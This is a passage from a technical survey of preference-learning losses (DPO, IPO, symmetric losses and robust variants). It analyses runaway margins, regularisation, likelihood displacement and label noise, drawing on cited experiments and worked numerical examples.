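- The learner has two candidate prediction functions. One is correct. The other puts the cost of option 1 at 0.0025 in the common situation and 0 in the rare one.

In about one sample in six, the rare situation appears exactly once and option 1 never incurs a cost. The correct function then has a total squared error of 0.25, all from the single rare example, while the wrong one has 0.06. A learner using squared error therefore selects the wrong function and takes option 2 in the common situation, for an average cost about 20 times the minimum. A learner using logarithmic loss selects the correct function, whose total loss is 0.8, compared with 25 for the wrong one.

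Squared error has the same weakness here as in the variance example. When noise is uneven, one noisy example can outweigh thousands of nearly noiseless ones. In preference training, the penalty for choosing a response is the chance that an annotator prefers the other one, so L* is small when annotators are nearly unanimous on most pairs. A model trained with the logarithmic rule should learn faster on such data if it can represent the true probabilities. The theory doesn't guarantee faster learning on pairs where annotators split 60 to 40.

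Experimental results are consistent with this. Foster and Krishnamurthy tested their methods on more than 500 classification datasets. Replacing squared error with the logarithmic loss in an existing algorithm gave a net advantage on 55 datasets, and their new method of choosing options added a net 11. But the squared-error version used a linear model and the logarithmic version a generalised linear model, so the link changed along with the rule and the results don't separate the two effects. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, also report that logarithmic losses, called cross-entropy losses in machine learning, can outperform squared error in linear reinforcement learning.

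### Why some bounds grow exponentially with the reward range

Near-unanimous pairs are easy to predict, but their margins are hard to estimate. Under the logistic link, a small error in the probability corresponds to an error in the margin that is larger by a factor of

1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

The factor is 4 at a margin of 0, about 150 at 5 and about 22,000 at 10. Earlier guarantees for RLHF first bound the error in the preference probabilities and then convert it into an error in the rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential terms in those guarantees to this conversion. The same factor appears in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), which recovers a hidden cost from repeated yes-or-no labels by inverting the logistic curve.

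Part of this growth comes from the method of proof. If the bound on the probability error doesn't account for the lower noise in near-certain labels, the required number of labels grows with the square of the factor. The actual variance of an estimated margin is about 1/(n · p(1 − p)), so the number needed grows only in proportion to the factor. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 requires 16 labels at a margin of 0, about 600 at a margin of 5 and about 88,000 at a margin of 10.

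Changing the scoring rule cannot remove this remaining growth. Every strictly proper rule gives the same estimate on a single pair, and the logarithmic rule already has the lowest variance across pairs. The growth remains because annotators who almost always make the same choice reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

Choosing different pairs to compare can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose two good responses have rewards 5 and 7 higher than a weak one. They beat it 99.3 and 99.9 per cent of the time, so telling them apart by comparing each with the weak one takes roughly 900 labels per response. If annotators compare the two good responses directly, they prefer the better one 88 per cent of the time, and a few labels are usually enough. Chen and colleagues build their algorithm on this idea. It keeps DPO's logistic loss, adds a bonus for exploration, and periodically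 updates the model that supplies the second response, so that the comparisons stay informative. They prove that the number of labels it needs grows polynomially with the reward range instead of exponentially.

### From excess loss to lost accuracy

A developer may care less about exact margins than about whether the model prefers the right response. Wills and colleagues measure this by preference accuracy, the chance that the sign of the model's margin agrees with a random annotator's choice. Using standard results on the logistic loss, they show that

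lost accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess logarithmic loss).

Both quantities are relative to the best possible predictor of any kind, not only the best in the model's class. An excess loss of 0.02 guarantees that the model loses at most 20 percentage points of accuracy. This limit falls to 10 points at an excess loss of 0.005 and to one point at 0.00005.

The proof starts with a single pair. If the model's probability p is on the wrong side of one half, the accuracy lost on that pair is |2η − 1|, which is at most 2|η − p|. Pinsker's inequality bounds |η − p| by the square root of half the KL divergence, and the KL divergence is the excess logarithmic loss. The bound still holds after averaging over pairs because the square root is concave.

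The bound can be almost exact. If η is 0.6 and the model's forecast is just under 0.5, the excess logarithmic loss is 0.0201 and the bound is 20.1 points, while the model actually loses 20 points of accuracy. The bound can also be very loose. The misspecified citation model in the previous section had an excess logarithmic loss of 0.035, which gives a bound of 26 points, but it lost no accuracy because both of its forecasts were on the correct side of one half.

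Adding a finite-sample guarantee makes the bound looser still. One part of the term that Wills and colleagues add for sampling error is

2 log(1 + e^(2B)) · √(log(2/α)/(2n)),

where rewards lie between −B and B and the guarantee fails with probability at most α. With B = 5, α = 0.05 and 100,000 labels, this part alone is 0.086, which allows a loss of 41 points. Getting it down to the level needed for a one-point guarantee would take about 300 billion labels. It does at least grow only in proportion to the reward range, because it concerns predictions and not the rewards themselves.

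The inequality of Wills and colleagues is consistent with the near-synonym example of Mohri and Zhong, in which a model has a small excess loss but ranks two responses wrongly. Mohri and Zhong measure the excess against the best model in the class, which also has to give the two responses almost equal rewards. The inequality instead uses the excess over the best loss of any predictor. If annotators unanimously prefer one response, that excess is 0.693 at a margin of zero, so the inequality gives no guarantee about how the model ranks the pair.

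Such inequalities do not show which loss is better. The Brier rule has one too, since its excess loss is the average of (p − η)²:

lost accuracy ≤ 2 × √(excess Brier loss).

The constant is 2 instead of √2 only because the loss is scaled differently. In the example with η = 0.6 and a forecast just under 0.5, the excess Brier loss is 0.01 and the bound is again 20 points. A fair comparison would also require measuring how much excess loss remains under each rule after training on the same labels, which the inequalities do not show.

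Proving that one loss is better than another requires an upper bound on the error of the first and a lower bound on the error of the second, both on the same problem. Two upper bounds are not enough, because either could be far above the true error. Wang and colleagues provide both kinds of bound for the logarithmic and squared losses, but only when the model is correct and the best choice is almost never wrong.

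## One label per pair: runaway margins and regularisation

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed frequency on a pair is 0 or 1 even if the true preference probability η is 0.7. A model flexible enough to fit every label then treats a 70 per cent preference as unanimous. A few more labels do not always help, because the annotators may still all agree. With η = 0.8, three annotators all agree 52 per cent of the time, and ten annotators 11 per cent.

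When a pair has only one label, its loss is f(z), with no f(−z) term to balance it. The outcome then depends on whether f keeps falling as the margin z grows.

### What each loss does with a single label

Suppose the pair has its own adjustable margin, which starts at zero, and gradient descent takes very small steps. Let t be the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The margin grows at the rate −f′(z). For the logistic loss this rate is 1/(1 + e^z), which gives

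z + e^z = t + 1,

so z is close to log t once t is large. The Savage loss has a rate of about 2e^(−2z) at large margins, so its margin grows like ½ log t. For the squared loss the rate is 2(1 − z), and z = 1 − e^(−2t).

| Loss | Scoring rule | Link | z at t = 100 | z at t = 10,000 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | logarithmic | logistic | 4.57 | 9.21 | grows like log t |
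| Savage | Brier | logistic | 2.83 | 5.28 | grows like ½ log t |
| Sigmoid | linear | logistic | 4.51 | 9.21 | grows like log t |
| Squared (IPO) | Brier | linear | 1 | 1 | stops at 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | Brier | linear | 1 | 1 | stops at 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | linear | none recovers η | 1 | 1 | stops at 1 |
| Ramp | linear | linear, cut off | 1 | 1 | stops at 1 |

If a pair's only label favours the first response, every strictly proper rule is lowest at p = 1. The linear link reaches p = 1 at a margin of 1, while the logistic link approaches it only as the margin goes to infinity. The squared and Savage losses both use the Brier rule, but minimising the squared loss gives a margin of 1 because its link is linear, while minimising the Savage loss increases the margin without limit because its link is logistic. With the linear score, the margin likewise grows without limit under the sigmoid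 loss but not under the ramp loss.

With the logistic link, the scoring rule affects only how fast the margin grows. For a symmetric beta-family rule with exponent a, the margin grows like (log t)/(1 + a), so a = 8 would slow the growth to a ninth of DPO's but never stop it. The linear link bounds the margin only if the loss stops falling at z = 1. The logarithmic rule with a linear link, −log((1 + z)/2), is still falling there, so a developer would have to cut it off.

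DPO's margin grows slowly, at a logarithmic rate. It passes 0.85, the correct value for η = 0.7, at t = 2.2, and reaches 2.2 (p = 0.9) at about t = 10 and 4.6 (p = 0.99) at about t = 103. Once the margin is large, training ten times as long adds only 2.3. But if β = 0.1, that increase multiplies the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by e^23, or about ten billion.

IPO's margin is bounded but still inaccurate. If η = 0.7 on many pairs with one label each, a fully flexible model trained with IPO gives 70 per cent of them a margin of 1 and the rest a margin of −1, although the correct margin is 0.4 on all of them. The bound limits how far one label can move the language model, but one label doesn't contain enough information to determine η for its pair.

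### Why β cannot restrain DPO

This problem is the main reason Azar and colleagues proposed IPO. In their framework, the best language model multiplies the reference odds of A against B by

exp([average Ψ for A − average Ψ for B]/τ),

where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. For DPO, Ψ is the log-odds of the preference probability, which is infinite when annotators always prefer A. Dividing infinity by a larger τ still gives infinity, so B ends up with zero probability however strong the penalty. For IPO, Ψ never exceeds 1, and a larger τ always keeps the model closer to its reference.

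A decomposition by Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, helps to explain this. They split the DPO loss into a part that depends on the labels and a part that does not. On one pair where a fraction p̂ of the labels favour the first response, the average loss is

−(p̂ − ½)z + log(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)).

The second term is lowest at z = 0 and acts as a regulariser. At large margins it grows like z/2. If p̂ is below 1, the first term falls more slowly than the regulariser grows, so the loss is lowest at a finite margin. If p̂ is 1, the two terms almost cancel, leaving log(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps shrinking as z grows. The same split for IPO gives a regulariser of z², which outgrows the label term whatever p̂ is.

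Two-stage RLHF has the same infinite optimum in its first stage, because the reward model also minimises the logistic loss. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF does better in practice because developers regularise the reward model and leave it underfitted. Reinforcement learning then balances a finite reward against the KL penalty. If the reward gap is 3 and β is 1, the odds of the preferred response over the other rise only about twentyfold. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

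Their main demonstration is a bandit problem in which a model chooses among three responses without a prompt. The reference model produces each response equally often. The data contain three labels: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO model produced A almost every time at every value of τ tested, while the IPO model stayed near the reference model when τ was large. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with six losses at β = 1. The models trained with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, whose links are unbounded, all converged to A. The other three stayed closer to the reference model.

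However, the bounded losses give different results. Under the hinge and truncated quadratic losses, A can lead C by 2 without penalty, so small-step training ends with margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The squared loss pulls the margin of A over C back towards 1. It is minimised by margins of ⅔, ⅔ and 4/3, which give probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15.

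The opposite case is probably more common in real data. If a response loses every comparison, DPO pushes its probability towards zero, whatever the value of τ. When the number of possible responses is huge, many will appear only once, so a single loss is enough to cause this.

Tang and colleagues reply that unbounded losses behave reasonably well because real preferences are "almost never deterministic". This is true of η, but a single label is 0 or 1 whatever η is, so the reply holds only if the model cannot fit each label separately. If similar pairs have conflicting labels and the model has to give them similar margins, they act like one pair with several labels, and the logistic loss has a finite optimum. The other reply is that training stops early. Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as an extra form of regularisation, and it can be effective because the margins grow so slowly.

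### Near the reference model, smooth losses resemble IPO

A run that stops early may never leave the region where the losses behave alike. Tang and colleagues analyse this region with a Taylor expansion. When ρ, the difference of log-probability ratios, is small,

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½f″(0)β²ρ².

Since f′(0) is negative, the second term favours a larger ρ, while the third penalises movement away from the reference model. Completing the square turns this into IPO's loss, (β′ρ − 1)², apart from a constant and a scale factor, with

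β′ = |f″(0)/f′(0)| · β.

The logistic loss has f′(0) = −½ and f″(0) = ¼, so the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| is ½. For the squared loss, the values are −2 and 2, so the ratio is 1. At the start of training, DPO therefore needs twice IPO's β for the same regularisation. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that squared losses worked best at a lower β than DPO.

The ratio depends on the link, not the scoring rule. It equals 2/ψ′(½), where ψ′(½) is the link's slope at probability ½. That slope is 4 for the logistic link and 2 for the linear link. The Savage loss uses IPO's scoring rule, but its derivatives of −¼ and ⅛ give DPO's ratio of ½.

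The approximation fails when the margin starts to run away. It replaces the logistic pull, 1 − σ(z), with ½ − z/4. At z = 1 this gives 0.25, close to the true 0.27, but at z = 2 it gives zero when the true pull is 0.12. Under the approximation, DPO would stop at a margin of 2 on a pair with a single label, but the actual margin keeps growing. The ratio can therefore help in choosing β for short runs, but it doesn't measure how well a loss resists overfitting in long ones.

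### Why the penalty is not the intended KL divergence

The penalty in the Taylor expansion is the average of ρ² over pairs in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence in RLHF is an average over responses the model itself produces. Tang and colleagues show that the two would push the model in the same direction if the pairs came from the current model. Offline datasets are fixed, so the match gets worse as the model moves away from whatever produced the data.

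Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2, and the dataset compares only A with B. A trained model that gives A and B 0.04 each and C 0.92 has ρ = 0 on that pair, so the offline penalty is zero. But the KL divergence is 1.22, and 92% of the time the model now gives C, a response that no annotator compared.

Tang and colleagues construct a different counterexample, in which the model is a shifted copy of its reference distribution. The offline penalty has several local minima at shifts other than zero, so reducing it does not necessarily reduce the KL divergence. When they trained language models to summarise text, the penalty and the KL divergence rose and fell together near the reference model, but became less closely related when β was small and the model moved further away.

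### What long training does to rankings

If training continues, the outcome depends on whether the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters ranks every training pair correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied this case for models that are linear in their parameters. Under the logistic loss, the parameters θ grow as

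θ(t) = θ̂ log t + a much smaller remainder,

where θ̂ is the maximum-margin solution, the direction that makes the smallest margin in the data as large as possible for parameters of a given overall size. The pull on a pair shrinks like e^(−z), so after a while nearly all of it comes from the pairs with the smallest margins, and training mostly raises those. The loss falls like 1/t, but the direction of θ approaches its limit only like 1/log t.

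The Savage loss also has an exponential right tail, but it falls outside this theorem because its slope vanishes for very negative margins. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers a wider family of tails that includes it. If training drives the loss to zero and the directions of the parameters and gradients converge, as the paper assumes, then the parameters approach the same direction under the logistic and Savage losses. This direction determines how a linear model ranks new pairs, so changing only the scoring rule does not change the final ranking, although it still affects the size of the margins and how quickly they grow.

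The squared loss can end up with a different ranking. Suppose a reward model scores a response as a times the number of sources it cites, plus b if it contains a worked example. There are two training pairs:

- The preferred response cites one more source than the rejected one.
- The preferred response cites two more sources and is the only one with a worked example.

The squared loss is lowest when both margins are 1, so a = 1 and 2a + b = 1, which makes b = −1. The model then penalises worked examples, even though the only response with one was preferred. Starting from a = b = 0, the logistic and Savage losses always push b upwards, so the model learns to favour the response with a worked example when a new pair differs in nothing else. From the same start, training with the hinge loss stops at a = 1 and b = 1/7, though Nacson and colleagues note that the stopping point generally depends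 on where training begins. IPO's bound on the margin can distort what the model learns from easy pairs, because the squared loss penalises a margin above 1 as heavily as one equally far below it.

Gradient descent and Adam can also reach different rankings with the same loss. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which adapts the step size for each parameter. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, in linear logistic regression, Adam maximises the smallest margin relative to the size of the parameters, where size means the largest absolute value among them. Gradient descent also maximises the smallest margin, but with size based on the sum of squares.

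Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the maximum-margin result to DPO by treating each margin as a linear function of the change in the model's parameters. They tested the prediction by adding up each pair's pull during training. In GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 pairs, the top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11 per cent of the total pull at first and 40 to 44 per cent after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Normal preference training is far shorter, but Sasaki and Sato also report some concentration within three epochs in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

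Larger margins do not necessarily make rankings worse. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its loss on validation data rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but its error rate fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. The classifier assigned higher probability to its few remaining wrong answers, which raised the average loss. A developer who only needs a reward model to rank responses may not mind this. In DPO, however, the margin measures how far the language model has moved, so a growing margin can do harm even if the rankings improve.

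### Newer losses with a finite target

Other researchers have followed IPO in giving the margin a finite target. Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, argues that DPO contradicts its own derivation, because the RLHF solution requires ρ to equal a finite value, the reward difference divided by β, while the DPO loss always falls as ρ grows. The contradiction comes more from having too few labels per pair than from the loss. With enough labels on a pair, DPO's optimum is the log-odds of η, which equals the reward difference under Bradley-Terry.

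The main part of Tan's proposed loss is

f(z) = −z e^(−z),

which is lowest at z = 1. Like IPO, it gives narrow and overwhelming preferences the same target when each pair has one label. Its tails are quite different from IPO's. Above the target, the pull back towards 1 peaks at 0.14 and then fades. Below zero it becomes enormous, reaching about 890 at z = −5, compared with 12 for the squared loss and less than 1 for DPO. One badly misranked pair could therefore dominate an update.

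Tan also claims that this loss avoids a gradient explosion that occurs in DPO as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero. For β below 1, though, the gradients of both losses explode when taken with respect to that probability, and neither explodes when taken with respect to its logarithm. In Tan's experiments, GPT-4 chose the new method's responses over DPO's 56.5 per cent of the time for a Qwen model and 53.7 per cent for a Llama model. The new method changes both the scoring rule and the link and adds a term for the rejected response, so these results do not show that the finite target caused the improvement.

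Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, also apply the target to a different quantity. They take each response's average log-probability per token, then divide the difference between the two averages by the absolute value of their sum. If the preferred response averages −1.0 and the rejected one −1.5, the ratio is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. The loss is the squared distance to a target ξ, with a much lighter penalty above the target than below it, so it lies between the squared and truncated quadratic losses. The developer sets ξ from the model's ratios before training, for example at their 90th to 95th percentile when most gaps are small. This makes ξ easier to choose than β, but it is still the same for every pair.

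### Both responses can lose probability

A target for the margin z does not determine the probability of either response, because adding the same number to both log-probabilities leaves z unchanged. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination. Fan and colleagues' ratio has a similar problem, since average log-probabilities of −2 and −3 give the same ratio, 0.2, as −1.0 and −1.5. In the training run they show, however, the preferred response became more likely.

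Models often move in this direction, as in Lambert's Olmo 1B run. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same pattern in a 410-million-parameter model, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that both probabilities also fall on test data. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be better or worse than the preferred one.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". They trace this to the vectors the network uses to represent words. The update moves the model along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", and the subtraction cancels most of what the two words have in common. Words that align with the remaining difference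 gain probability, even if they mean the opposite of "No". IPO gave similar results, even though it stops the margin at a finite value.

The same effect can weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop. It also worked better than the common remedy of adding a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred response.

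Guo and colleagues instead extend the regulariser to every possible response. Ordinary DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs, although it does not depend on the labels. To keep the computation manageable, they treat all unlabelled responses as one combined response, whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled ones. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the regulariser would then penalise moving probability from A and B to C, because that changes C's ratio to the reference model relative to theirs. With a suitable weight on the regulariser, their method also has a finite optimum, so it can address both the runaway margin and the loss of probability while keeping DPO's logistic link.

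## Wrong labels

A single label gives little information about η even when it is correct, and some labels are wrong. A label is wrong when it does not match the annotator's preference, perhaps because they misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Disagreement between annotators does not by itself make a label wrong. If 30 per cent of them prefer the second response, η includes their preference. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels are noisy, but it counts ambiguous comparisons as noise along with mistakes.

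The usual model flips each label with probability ε, which is below one half and the same for every pair. The chance that the recorded label favours the first response is then

η̃ = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = (1 − 2ε)η + ε.

A strictly proper rule has its lowest expected loss at the probability that generates the labels. A flexible model trained with any such rule on unlimited data therefore learns η̃ instead of η. Liang and colleagues prove this for DPO, but the same argument applies to the Brier and spherical rules.

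### How flips change the target

The effect on the margin depends on the link. With ε = 0.2, the targets change as follows.

| η | η̃ | Logistic margin, before and after | Fraction kept | IPO margin, before and after | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.41, 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.20, 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.85, 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94, 1.21 | 0.41 | 0.90, 0.54 | 0.60 |
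| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60, 1.35 | 0.29 | 0.98, 0.59 | 0.60 |

Flips multiply every IPO margin by 1 − 2ε. In terms of ρ, the difference of log-probability ratios, the expected IPO loss on a pair is, up to a constant,

(βρ − (1 − 2ε)(2η − 1))² = (1 − 2ε)² · ([β/(1 − 2ε)]ρ − (2η − 1))².

The right-hand side is the loss for clean labels with a larger β, multiplied by a constant. Flipping 20 per cent of labels therefore has the same effect on IPO's expected loss as raising β from 0.1 to 0.167, and lowering β to 0.06 cancels that effect. This holds even for a model that cannot fit every preference. A developer who tunes β against a reliable measure of quality can make the correction without knowing ε.

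DPO has no such remedy, because flips compress its large margins more than its small ones. Multiplying β by 0.41 would restore the target for ρ at η = 0.95, but the target at η = 0.6 would then be 45 per cent too large. With infinite data, flips also cap DPO's optimal margin at log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 when ε = 0.2, which it reaches when annotators are unanimous.

Because flipped labels shrink large margins more than small ones, the resulting preferences also no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 2 and B's exceeds C's by 2, so A's exceeds C's by 4. After 20 per cent of labels flip, the log-odds are 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and 1.32 for A over C. No reward function can reproduce all three, since the first two would have to add up to the third. Preferences that fit the linear link still fit it after flips, because all the margins shrink by the same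 factor.

A reward model can still rank responses correctly when some of its training labels are flipped. Flips never move the probability that one response is preferred to another across one half. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, a model trained with the logarithmic loss ranks responses by average win rate. Flips apply the same increasing function to every win rate, so the ranking stays the same.

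With unlimited data, replacing the logarithmic rule with the Brier rule gives little protection against wrong labels. The earlier reward model scores a response as θ times the number of sources it cites. If the true θ is 1 and 20 per cent of labels are flipped, the fitted θ is 0.427 under the logarithmic rule and 0.435 under the Brier rule.

### Flipped labels in a finite dataset

With limited data, how strongly each flipped label moves the model also matters. If the model correctly gives a response a 95 per cent chance of winning but a flipped label marks it as the loser, the pull in the wrong direction is 0.95 under the logarithmic rule and only 0.09 under the Brier rule with the same link function.

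The Brier rule does not distinguish wrong labels from right ones, so it weakens the pull of correct labels on that pair by the same factor. If annotators are unanimous and ε = 0.2, both rules pull the forecast from 0.95 down towards 0.8, with an average strength of 0.15 for the logarithmic rule and 0.014 for the Brier rule. The Brier rule still helps because the model drifts towards the wrong target more slowly, and one flipped label does less damage to other pairs through shared parameters.

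### Symmetric losses

Some losses keep the same minimum whatever the flip rate. A margin loss is symmetric if

f(z) + f(−z) = K

for some constant K. Let R be a model's expected loss on clean labels. If every label were reversed, each f(z) would become f(−z), which equals K − f(z), so the expected loss would be K − R. When a fraction ε of labels flip, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)R + ε(K − R) = (1 − 2ε)R + εK.

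Flips therefore only rescale and shift the loss. A model with a lower expected loss than another on clean labels also has a lower one on flipped labels. Nishimori and colleagues use this property in symmetric preference optimisation (SymPO), which applies a symmetric loss to DPO's margin.

This works because differentiating the condition gives f′(z) = f′(−z), so a wrong label's gradient is equal and opposite to a right one's at every margin. If 20% of labels are wrong (ε = 0.2), each cancels one right label, which leaves 60% of the gradient that clean labels would give. Under DPO's loss, one wrong label at a margin of 3 cancels about 20 right ones at the same margin.

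The sigmoid and ramp losses are symmetric, with K = 1. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, is the hinge loss without its flat part, and it is also symmetric, with K = 2. A convex symmetric loss has to be a straight line, because symmetry makes f(z) equal to K − f(−z), which is concave whenever f is convex. A developer who wants a symmetric loss must therefore choose between a non-convex loss and one that falls without limit as the margin grows.

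The drawback of a loss with f′(z) = f′(−z) is that the model learns no probabilities. Putting this condition into the earlier formula for the infinite-data optimum gives η = ½ at every margin, so no finite margin represents a preference of 0.6 or 0.9. As a result, when a direct method uses the sigmoid loss, only early stopping and shared parameters limit how far the language model moves.

Some of this information loss is unavoidable. Labels generated with η = 0.95 and 20 per cent flips have the same distribution as labels generated with η = 0.77 and no flips. Without other information about the flip rate ε, no loss function can recover η in both cases.

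### Tests of symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues first trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They set each image's true reward to its digit, used Bradley-Terry probabilities to label the pairs, and then flipped the labels at various rates. The table shows the percentage of test pairs on which the network gave the larger digit the higher reward, averaged over five runs.

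| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Sigmoid | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 |

Even the data without flips contain misleading labels. Under Bradley-Terry, a 3 beats a 4 about 27 per cent of the time, and if all digits are equally common, about 9 per cent of labels favour the smaller digit. This may explain why the sigmoid and ramp losses perform best even on these data.

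The logistic loss's collapse at 40 per cent is a finite-data effect, since its infinite-data optimum still has the right sign on every pair. The network trained for 100 epochs with one label per pair, so it had ample opportunity to fit the flipped labels. Performance with the ramp loss also fell by 21 points. Its symmetry keeps the minimum of the expected loss in the same place, but noisier labels make estimates of that minimum from a finite sample less accurate.

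The differences were smaller with language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its responses with reference answers. When 40 per cent of the labels were flipped, the win rate fell from 60.3 to 55.5 per cent for DPO, from 63.3 to 60.7 for the sigmoid loss and from 61.2 to 59.5 for the ramp loss. The sigmoid loss then led DPO by 5.2 points, but it had already led by 3.0 without added flips. On a second dataset, Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, the ramp loss had almost the same win rate as DPO at 40 per cent flips (79.7 against 79.6 per cent).

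All the losses used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, but this did not regularise them equally. At a margin of zero, the sigmoid loss has half DPO's slope and no curvature, so it lacks the quadratic penalty that holds DPO near its reference model. Part of the sigmoid loss's lead could come from this difference, and tuning β for each loss might change the result. The significance tests compare ten sets of generated responses, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

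### Corrections that use the flip rate

A developer who knows ε can try to recover η itself. One early proposal was conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, described in 2023. It applies label smoothing, treating each label as if it were partly its opposite:

(1 − ε)f(z) + εf(−z),

where f is the logistic loss. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that this is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of a noisy label. Minimising the bound does not undo the flips, however. It applies them a second time, since the optimal forecast is (1 − 2ε)η̃ + ε. With η = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, the recorded probability is 0.77 and cDPO's forecast is 0.66. What cDPO does provide is a finite target for a pair with one label, a margin of 1.39 in this case, so it is better suited to runaway margins than to wrong labels.

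Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the second term instead. Their robust DPO (rDPO) loss is

[(1 − ε)f(z) − εf(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals f(z), the loss on the clean label, so its infinite-data optimum is the true η. The same correction works for any margin loss, but its effect varies. For IPO, it only moves the target for a labelled pair from 1 to 1/(1 − 2ε), which is the same as lowering β. For a symmetric loss, it changes nothing but the scale and a constant. For the logistic loss, it simplifies to

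f(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε),

which adds a constant to the pull. With ε = 0.2, that constant is one third.

The constant makes the single-label problem worse. The pull never falls below one third, so the margin grows in proportion to training time rather than to its logarithm. In the earlier small-step example, DPO's margin on a pair with one label was 4.57 at t = 100, whereas rDPO's would be over 33. The problem can remain even with several labels. With η = 0.95, ε = 0.2 and ten labels, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least eight favour the first response, in which case rDPO has no finite optimum on that pair. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proofs by restricting the parameters to a fixed range.

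Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build the flips into the link. Their loss is

−log[(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

With p = σ(z), the loss becomes −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)], apart from a constant. This is the logarithmic loss on the predicted probability of the recorded label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the same loss and rejected it as biased, because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. But it still has the same optimum as the clean loss, because the logarithmic rule makes the predicted probability of the recorded label equal η̃, which happens exactly when p = η.

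rDPO and this loss therefore have the same link and differ only in the scoring rule. Since the loss of Wang and colleagues is a logarithmic loss on the recorded labels, it has the lower large-sample variance when the model and ε are correct. In the citation example with θ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the variance formula implies that rDPO needs 36 per cent more labels for the same precision. Its pull on confidently wrong pairs is also strong, while the pull of the other loss fades to zero.

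In this example, even the more efficient loss needs about six times as many labels as maximum likelihood needs on clean data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² by comparing upper bounds, which gives 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4. The true factor is larger in this example because flipped labels do the most harm to nearly unanimous pairs, whose clean labels are the most informative.

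### What happens when ε is wrong

Developers rarely know the flip rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume it in their proofs and recommend choosing it by cross-validation. If a developer assumes a rate ε̂, both corrections aim for a forecast of

(η̃ − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂),

or for certainty if this falls outside 0 to 1. Suppose η = 0.7 and no labels flip. Assuming 20 per cent flips gives a forecast of 0.83, and assuming 40 per cent gives a forecast of 1.

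Wang and colleagues nevertheless prove that overestimating ε is harmless for their loss. The proof assumes that the true preference is always certain, so η is 0 or 1 and any disagreement is noise. Under that assumption, a forecast of 1 is correct. If annotators really disagree, an overestimate exaggerates their preferences but still ranks every pair correctly.

As the assumed rate approaches one half, the loss becomes proportional to the sigmoid loss. The parameter a therefore moves the loss gradually from DPO, where the model learns the recorded probabilities, to a symmetric loss, where it learns only the order. In tests on dialogue data, a version rescaled to keep its largest gradient at 1 worked best with larger values of a.

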